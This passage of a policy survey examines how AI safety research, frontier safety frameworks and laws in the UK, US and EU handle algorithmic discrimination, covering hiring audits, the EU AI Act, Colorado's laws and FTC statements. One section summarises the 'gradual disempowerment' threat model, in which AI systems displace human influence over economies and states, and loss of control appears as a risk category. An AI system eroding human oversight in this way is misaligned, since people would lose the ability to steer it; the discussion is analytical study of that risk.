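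Silva and Oduro worry that in such a merger, safety researchers would absorb work on race on their field's existing terms, which could mean reducing it to another automated benchmark. A joint study of toxicity filters would be a good test of whether the communities can avoid this. Safety researchers could measure how much dangerous text a filter blocks, while speakers of African American English help decide which of their own words it should allow.

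## What AI safety agendas have taken up

AI safety researchers have openly borrowed the sociotechnical method from research on discrimination, but they arrived at structural explanations of harm largely on their own and have mostly left discrimination itself to others. Suppose several large employers screen CVs with a language model that marks down older applicants. A safety team that tests the model for age bias is studying discrimination itself. A team that watches how recruiters use the scores is using the sociotechnical method, whatever harm it is looking for. A team that asks why so many employers depend on similar models, and why no single employer can fix the result, is looking for a structural explanation.

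### Evaluation in three layers

Google DeepMind borrowed the method most directly. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued that tests of a model alone cannot show whether it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and where. They credited the idea to fairness research, including Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 account of bias and the paper by Selbst and colleagues on abstraction. Co-author William Isaac had also co-written the study of predictive policing in Oakland.

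The paper proposes testing at three layers, each adding more of the surrounding context. The misinformation examples in the table are the paper's main illustration, and the discrimination examples come from elsewhere in the text.

| Layer | Misinformation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model and its parts do in isolation | Does the model produce false statements? | Does it produce stereotypes, or work less well in some languages? |
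| Human interaction: what happens when people use it | Do users believe the statements, given how the product labels them? | Does the product work equally well for different groups of users? |
| Systemic impact: what happens to society, the economy or the environment | Does public trust in the media fall? | Who gains from the technology, and does a shared model make many decisions alike? |

Researchers can work on all three layers at once. For example, before a company releases a model, an economist can study how a comparable older technology affected jobs. The layers also affect one another, since the opinions of the people who rate a model's answers shape its later behavior.

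Weidinger and colleagues then collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and three-quarters tested only text. They found four evaluations of audio and none of video. Representational harm had 83 evaluations, but many measured a narrow set of stereotypes, such as which jobs a model associates with men and women. Several tests of discrimination covered sex or skin colour but left out age, disability, religion and social class. A company that relied on them could have missed the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues later found.

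Weidinger and colleagues also argued that developers should test capability, that companies building products on a model should test how people interact with those products, and that governments and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact. They wanted outsiders to keep some tests secret, because a test becomes less informative once developers tune a model to it. They also wanted bad results to have consequences, such as delaying a release.

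They hoped the framework would help the ethics and safety communities coordinate, and it does suit both. For example, to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, researchers can test whether it gives accurate instructions (capability), study whether a novice can follow them (interaction), and examine whether suppliers would notice the order for materials (systemic). Researchers have adopted the vocabulary, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) presents the three layers as a guide for language-technology research. Practice has changed less, since hardly any of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted studied people.

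### Lessons from accident engineering

Weidinger and colleagues also drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. Its best-known theorist, Nancy Leveson, argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a valve that opens as designed can still cause an explosion if the operator has misread a gauge.

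Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of the AI Now Institute in New York, brought this approach to AI safety. Raji had co-written the second face-analysis audit, and Dobbe is an engineer now at Delft University of Technology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper from 2020, compared real failures with the categories in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

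In March 2018 a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could already review how operators had behaved, which is the obvious remedy for what safety research calls absent supervision. But US accident investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time, but he had come to rely on it too much, and the car's way of checking his attention, through the steering wheel, did not work well enough.

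Their third case is an IBM tool for recommending treatments, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they trained the tool on official guidelines and published studies instead. Regulators then approved an important new drug on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change the tool's recommendations. The centre ended the project before any doctor used the tool to treat a patient. As with the health algorithm that predicted costs, the developers had substituted available data for the data they needed.

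Raji and Dobbe concluded that investigators hardly ever trace such failures to a technical malfunction. Three chosen cases cannot establish that. The Tesla case partly contradicts it, since the car also failed to recognise the lorry it hit. But the cases show that a safety feature can work while the people responsible for it ignore it.

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied Leveson's ideas directly to discrimination. Like Selbst and colleagues, Dobbe wanted engineers to draw system boundaries more widely. If a predictive policing system includes the police who record arrests and act on the predictions, discriminatory policing becomes a hazard that the design has to prevent. Dobbe also used Leveson's four conditions for controlling any process to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

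| Condition | What safe control requires | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Aims and safety limits that someone enforces | There were no safeguards against false accusations |
| Action | A way to affect the process | Risk scores influenced decisions about families |
| Observation | Accurate information about the process | The inputs were illegitimate |
| Model | An understanding of how the process responds | Nobody considered what a false accusation would do to a family |

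A designer who had included the families in the analysis could have set a limit in advance, such as requiring a fair hearing before anyone has to repay anything. That limit would protect people even if the model stayed biased. Dobbe cites Lum and Isaac, Ruha Benjamin, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, so in this case safety engineering drew on discrimination research.

Later papers have used this safety engineering for different purposes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which cites Dobbe, applies STPA, one of Leveson's methods, to the most capable models, whose safety depends on how input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and other processes work together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should analyse their own organisation as well as their models. *Unsafe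 at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for responsible AI from past disasters, such as giving safety staff senior posts and rewarding employees who habitually look for problems.

In a hazard analysis of this kind, the analyst first chooses which losses to prevent. If the list includes stolen software and loss of control but not unfair rejections, even a thorough analysis will miss discrimination. Safety researchers can therefore adopt the whole method without addressing discrimination.

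### Structural risk

In February 2019, while fairness researchers were warning about abstraction, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented people worried about powerful AI with a structural argument against the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents (*Thinking About Risks From AI*, 2019). Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a criminal acts or a system fails, so both lead to remedies aimed at a single person or company.

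Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to accidents and misuse. It arises when technology changes the situation decision-makers face. Some historians think railways contributed to the First World War in this way. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, which forced governments to decide quickly and commit completely. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. To identify a structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would remain much the same if one person or company behaved better. They compare it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

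AI can change the structure, for example by helping one state locate another's nuclear missiles, which would give even a government that only wanted to defend itself a reason to strike first. Structure also affects how people build AI, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated with the same Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe used. The car had detected the woman in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that sudden stops would make it look worse than rivals' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

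This closely resembles Iris Marion Young's account of how Sandy became homeless without anyone breaking a rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for help from scholars who study how segregation can arise without anyone intending it, yet they gave "accidental algorithmic bias" as an example of a risk that single companies can handle. Evolv's experience suggests otherwise. It stopped using commuting distance because it might be a proxy for race, but other companies kept using it, which makes the problem look structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test.

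Safety researchers developed the idea further. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, connects structural risk to Andrew Critch's work on how harm can emerge from many interacting companies and machines. It also warns that the category has vague boundaries, because nearly every risk has some structural causes.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed structural argument in AI safety is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

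"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the US economy, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate citizens and avoid provoking them. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, those reasons weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies could come to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

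Each step towards this outcome may make sense for whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that does not, and a country that refuses to automate its army falls behind its rivals. Repairing one system can also weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their income but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

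Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In the worse one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent either, since every system could follow its instructions while the economy as a whole stopped serving people.

The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not estimate how likely any of this is. Much depends on whether AI will replace nearly all human work and whether institutions would abandon people they no longer needed. Oil states are suggestive evidence on the second point, but Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

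### Borrowed or reached separately

Both structural arguments seem to have developed mostly apart from discrimination research. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reason from war, arms races and markets. *Gradual Disempowerment* mainly cites economics, research on cultural evolution and earlier writing on existential risk. It cites none of the well-known studies of algorithmic discrimination, and one of its few references close to the subject is a review of ethical issues in AI recruitment.

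The main link between structural research on algorithmic bias and AI safety is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who used Young's theory to analyse Mandy's loan. She also proposed the "accumulative" hypothesis of existential risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this hypothesis as a precursor to their own work. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens on how people and social systems shape each other, and Young had earlier drawn on Giddens too.

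Unlike Young, who compared social groups, Kulveit and colleagues mostly compare humans with machines, and they set aside in a footnote whether present institutions are just. A state that served most citizens well but neglected a small minority could count as fairly well aligned in their sense. They do mention legal discrimination as an example of how culture and the state can work together to harm people. They also compare a possible human future to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but have little influence.

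That comparison points to evidence they could have made more use of. If institutions serve people largely because they need those people's work or votes, groups they could do without should already have fared worse. Historians and discrimination researchers have studied many such groups, and their findings would test the theory better than speculation about future economies.

Other safety researchers have moved the idea further from its social setting. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists it as "gradual loss of control", with a flowchart that runs from capable AI to lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. The paper does recommend social remedies, such as meeting people's economic needs.

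### Discrimination in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing the field has to an official summary. Its first full edition, by 96 experts, was published in January 2025 and divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classed bias as a malfunction, along with unreliable products and loss of control. The systemic risks were harm to the labour market, a global divide in AI research, concentrated markets, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. According to Silva and Oduro, the 2026 edition keeps the same three groups.

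Including bias gives the topic some standing, but "malfunction" describes many cases poorly. The health algorithm worked as its makers intended and still disadvantaged black patients. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first edition, Dobbe (2025) objects to calling the results of foreseeable failures "unintended harm". He was pleased that the experts recognised the need for system safety, but noted that their executive summary left it out. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, because safety depends on a particular use. If that means general tests are useless, it goes too far, because a model that refuses to help build weapons is safer than one that agrees, wherever people use it.

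The word "systemic" adds to the confusion, because it has several meanings in these debates.

| Source | What "systemic" refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination research | Disadvantage built into the normal working of institutions | Wages and rents that make one group less able to repay loans |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Effects on the surroundings of an AI system, from one hospital to a whole society | A shared model that makes many decisions alike |
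| International AI Safety Report | Risks from the wide use of general-purpose AI | Lost jobs |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Loss of control |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of human influence over several social systems at once | A government that no longer needs taxpayers |

A company can therefore promise to manage systemic risk and do nothing about systemic discrimination.

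### Frontier frameworks and system cards

Frontier safety frameworks commit a company to specific safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks focus on the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so they require no safeguards when a model treats racial groups unequally in hiring or housing.

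Among the frameworks that the 2026 International AI Safety Report covers, two are exceptions that address discrimination. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. NVIDIA's rule shows that a company can address discrimination in this kind of policy, though a review is a weaker commitment than a ban on release.

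One defence of the other companies is that discrimination does not fit the format, because a model either can or cannot give useful help with a weapon, whereas its fairness depends on the job, the instructions and the metric. A company could still set a narrower condition and, for example, refuse to sell a model for hiring if otherwise identical CVs get interviews at rates more than two percentage points apart. Choosing the test would be difficult. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps that simpler tests had missed, so a company could meet the threshold on a simpler test and still sell a biased product.

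In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported bias scores in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The scores came from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. BBQ is a capability test in Weidinger and colleagues' terms, and GPT-4 did almost perfectly on such tests despite its biased word associations. A company may delay a model because of a bad score, but a framework without a threshold for bias doesn't require it to.

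### How the British institute dropped bias

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute invited grant applications on societal issues, including the danger that AI in transport or the emergency services would reinforce bias.

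On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His reasons were that AI was becoming more capable in ways that mattered to national security, and that the public expected such a body to deal with the most serious risks. He also cited work on bias elsewhere in his department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and efforts to help organisations check the AI they use. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

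Critics doubted that anyone would take over the work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to address. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

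Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now welcomed scrutiny of AI in defence but feared that superficial checks would give unsafe systems official approval (Khlaaf, 2025). She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. Her objection would apply even if the institute still studied bias.

Kyle's letter only partly answers Birtwistle, because the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who are developing remedies for bias rather than testing the most capable models for it. Meyer also reported that the institute no longer seemed to be concerned with AI escaping human control. Kyle contradicted this in the letter, writing that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. The institute therefore dropped societal harms from its agenda but kept loss of control.

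Meyer saw the change as part of a British effort to align with Donald Trump's administration. That week, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to discuss opportunity instead of safety. The timing makes Meyer's interpretation plausible, although the British government gave its own reasons for not signing.

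The American institute soon changed in a similar way. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Kyle could cite other programmes that dealt with discrimination, whereas the US Justice Department rescinded parts of its anti-discrimination rules that December.

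### Whether to divide the work

There is a good case for letting security institutes leave discrimination to others. Few other bodies have the expertise and access to secrets needed to test whether a model can help design a weapon, whereas discrimination already has laws, courts and regulators. The sociotechnical critique even supports dividing the work this way, because if fairness depends on how an employer or a welfare office uses a model, testing the model alone in a laboratory will reveal little. Weidinger and colleagues assigned the testing of particular uses mainly to the companies that build the products.

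The objection to dividing the work this way is that someone else must be able to do the other half well. Kyle told the institute to test closed models as well as open ones, but a regulator that sees only an employer's finished product cannot examine the underlying model. Some bias originates in that model, such as the age bias that Bone and colleagues traced to post-training, and no single employer can correct it. Silva and Oduro add that the frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and therefore which research gets funded and published. A topic the frameworks leave out may end up with fewer experts as well as fewer rules.

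A strict division between safety and bias also fails when a safety measure discriminates. For example, a toxicity filter discriminates if it blocks harmless comments in African American English. A single setting determines both how much dangerous text and how much harmless text the filter lets through.

A security institute could deal with much of this without deciding what counts as discrimination. An equality regulator could specify a test, and the institute could run it on an unreleased model alongside its own tests. The regulator would still need the power to act on the result.

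## What laws and regulators have taken up

An equality regulator can act on a failed test only if it has a legal rule to enforce. Existing rules on algorithmic discrimination differ in what they require. Some require a metric, such as a published comparison of selection rates. Others require a process, such as assessing risks and keeping records. A few require an institution to change how it treats people, for example by letting them contest a decision or by giving up a tool.

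Suppose an employer's CV screener forwards 40 per cent of younger applicants to a recruiter but 30 per cent of equally qualified older ones. The employer's location determines whether anyone has to notice, explain or close that gap.

### NIST's guidance on bias

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurements and standards, took a sociotechnical view early. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Reva Schwartz and colleagues divided bias into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from institutions' rules and habits, human bias from how people think and judge, and statistical or computational bias from data and models. They drew bias as an iceberg with the statistical and computational kind at the tip, because it gets most of the attention, and warned that technical fixes alone would not be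 enough. An employer who followed their advice would study how recruiters use the screener's scores as well as how often they are wrong.

This advice is voluntary and concerns process. NIST included the same three kinds of bias in its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and following that framework would have counted towards a company's legal defence under Colorado's first AI law. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

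### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, comes closest to writing a fairness metric into law. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The auditor calculates:

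impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so the audit would reveal a tool that rejected every black woman even if its average rates were equal across sexes and across races. But the law sets no minimum ratio. If a screener forwards 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, which would fail the federal four-fifths rule, but the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The law does not require any calculation for age or disability.

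For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

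Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since applicants seldom know that software has screened them.

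### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly sets procedural requirements. It classifies systems as high-risk based on their use, and high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The company that supplies such a system must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also adequately represent the people on whom the system will be used. If the system keeps learning after release, the supplier must guard against feedback loops.

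The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or how large a gap between groups is allowed. The supplier of the CV screener would have to check whether its results differ between older and younger applicants, then justify its response. One supplier might equalise error rates, while another might only collect more data.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a regulator. The assessment moves attention from the model to the institution, as Selbst and colleagues wanted. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that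 use the systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not a private employer that uses a CV screener. It would have applied to Amsterdam for Smart Check and to Mandy's bank for its loan model.

The assessment might not have changed much in Amsterdam, which had already consulted welfare recipients and tested for bias. The Act does not require an organisation to follow the advice of the people it consults, or to abandon a project because of a bad assessment. Only its short list of bans addresses the second-wave question of whether a system should be used at all. One ban, in force since February 2025, forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits.

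### The 2026 omnibus

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were due in August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. The EU made the change partly because technical standards were behind schedule.

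A system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer could buy the CV screener in 2027 and keep using it unchanged without those duties ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

The omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, and the original Act relaxed this only for suppliers of high-risk systems. According to Orrick, the amendment extends the permission to other AI models and systems if the processing is strictly necessary. A company must first consider synthetic or non-sensitive data, limit who sees the sensitive data, and delete it on time. This removes an obstacle for some of the many product teams that have no data on race or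 sex, but it does not require companies to check for bias.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list in the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can show they have done so. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants.

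The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks that developers might consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
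- harmful manipulation

The final text also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. They must consider risks to fundamental rights, and the text gives non-discrimination as an example. But a developer can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind and then does not have to assess it further, a choice it does not have for the four named risks.

The case for the shorter list rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small model can discriminate as badly as a large one, so discrimination fits that definition less well than helping someone build a biological weapon does. The Act also has high-risk rules for hiring and credit, where a regulator can examine how a system is actually used.

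Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected in a March 2025 letter to the Commission that a code could not narrow what legislators had agreed. The Act gives them some support, because its definition of systemic risk mentions effects on fundamental rights and its preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks from general-purpose models. The omnibus has since strengthened their case by delaying the high-risk rules, which were supposed to deal with discrimination, by more than a year. Those rules also mostly bind whoever builds or uses the hiring product, who may be unable to correct a bias that began in the underlying model.

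### Colorado's two laws

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Its 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. The act defined discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it covered both of the main American legal theories of discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then replaced the law before it took effect.

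The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The final Senate vote was 34 to 1, and the governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and essential public services.

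| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |
| Duty to assess the system for discrimination | Yes, every year | None |
| Duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes, within 90 days of discovering it | None |
| Developer's documentation | Required | Required |
| New right for individuals to sue | No | No |

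Under the new Colorado law, the employer with the CV screener must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a "meaningful" human review. Under the law's definition, the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, training for the task and enough information about how the tool works. The reviewer must also look at the primary evidence without defaulting to the tool's output.

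This changes the institution, and it resembles the procedural protection that Dutch families lacked in the childcare benefits scandal. But it is poorly suited to finding discrimination, because a rejected applicant learns about only one decision. If the tool forwards 40 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of older ones, neither a rejected 55-year-old nor a reviewer who considers only her file can see that. The right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so she can fix a wrong date on her CV but cannot dispute her score. The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

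The act also exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law from most of its requirements, except when they are hiring. The patients whom the cost-predicting health algorithm passed over would therefore get little more than a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technology. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot owes no documentation if it does not sell the chatbot for decisions the act covers, although the bias may begin in the chatbot. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. In most cases, if a violation can be corrected, he must first allow 60 days to correct it. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work in the first year, enough to fund two-fifths of a post.

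The act does more for people who sue under existing discrimination law. Both the employer and the developer can be liable for an unlawful decision, each in proportion to its fault, and a vendor can't use a contract to pass its share to the customer. Employers must keep relevant records for at least three years, which may help a plaintiff compare groups. Complying with the act is not a defence to a discrimination claim. Employers and developers are therefore still liable for discrimination if someone proves it, even though Colorado dropped the duty to look for it in advance.

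### The FTC's accuracy argument

The federal government had attacked Colorado's first law while it was still on the books. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy in place of differing state rules. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

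The response was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared in draft on 1 July. Two law firms' summaries, Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), set out its reasoning, which has five steps:

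1. Companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems, and so imply that the outputs are as accurate as technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on this. One developer found that they accept outputs without checking the facts more than 90 per cent of the time.
3. A company that secretly steers outputs towards some other goal therefore misleads consumers about something important, which section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
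4. The motive makes no difference, so steering outputs to comply with a state law is deceptive too.
5. A state law that requires deception conflicts with the FTC Act, which overrides it.

Honest errors do not count as deception, and a company can avoid liability by prominently disclosing its other goals. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed, as one that appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological ends.

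The argument assumes that preventing discrimination makes a system less accurate, which is sometimes true. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants for flats in one group would pay their rent, and 60 of 100 in another, and a tool identifies them all correctly. If a law required equal approval rates and the tool approved 70 from each group, it would have to reject ten people in the first group who would pay and accept ten in the second who would not. Its accuracy would fall from 100 to 90 per cent.

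Reducing bias can make a tool more accurate. Suppose a tool screens 100 prospective tenants from each of two groups, and 80 in each group would pay their rent. The tool rejects everyone who would not pay, but approves 72 of those who would in the first group and only 56 in the second. It is right about 92 per cent of the first group and 76 per cent of the second. If better data let it correctly approve 72 in both groups, the disparity would disappear and overall accuracy would rise from 84 to 92 per cent. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment that eight other groups also signed, makes this point when it calls bias a source of inaccurate outputs. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that the FTC's position contradicts more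 than a decade of research on AI systems.

Colorado's first law was closer to the second case because it prohibited only unlawful impact, and American law permits some disparities that a business can justify. A company can often find a fairer model that predicts about equally well, as Upturn (2023), a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights, had already told federal officials.

"Accuracy" also depends on what a system predicts. The health algorithm, for example, was accurate about costs but not about illness. Under the FTC's theory, someone would have to decide which kind of accuracy the buyer had a right to expect.

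The people an AI system puts at risk are often not the ones who bought it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law points out that companies use AI on consumers as well as selling it to them, and that consumers may not know when it is being used on them. If a CV screener marks down older applicants, the FTC's theory protects the employer, as the customer, from undisclosed steering, but does not protect the applicants.

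The evidence about trust is mixed. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law cites surveys in which Americans distrust AI, and says the FTC identified no consumer who had been deceived by compliance with a state law. The surveys are consistent with the 90 per cent figure, since people may distrust a chatbot in general and still not check its answers. But not checking an answer is weak evidence of what people believe about how the company trained the model.

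Opposition also came from people who want less regulation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression* supports a uniform national policy and warns that excessive state rules can harm innovation. It nevertheless argues that choosing training data and setting rules for outputs are editorial judgements, which the First Amendment protects. It adds that major developers tell users outputs may be wrong, so they hardly promise accuracy.

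The FTC's claim to override state law is the weakest step in its argument. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that a company could have obeyed both federal and Colorado law by disclosing that it was following Colorado's. That leaves the FTC to show that the state law obstructs the purposes of Congress, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called that doctrine "incoherent" when he was a lawyer for Virginia. Moriarty advised the previous, Democratic chair, but the International Center for Law & Economics, which is on the other side of the debate, reaches much the same conclusion.

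The Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists the document as a proposed statement whose comment period closed on 31 July 2026. Even a final version would be only guidance, so a court would decide whether federal law overrides state law. The document could still influence companies, because their lawyers may advise against bias corrections that could prompt a federal investigation.

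### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A second set of federal measures goes further by limiting the use of disparate impact liability, the legal theory that most algorithmic discrimination cases need. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop using it as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its rules for federally funded programmes that December, without inviting public comment, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its lending rules, effective 21 July 2026, and that opponents are challenging the change in court.

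The FTC followed on 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It will still pursue lenders that discriminate intentionally. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* gives two main reasons for dropping other discrimination claims. The agency says that Congress never gave it the power to bring them. It also argues that almost every policy affects some groups differently, so the only reliable way for a business to avoid being sued is to balance its results by race, which is itself discrimination.

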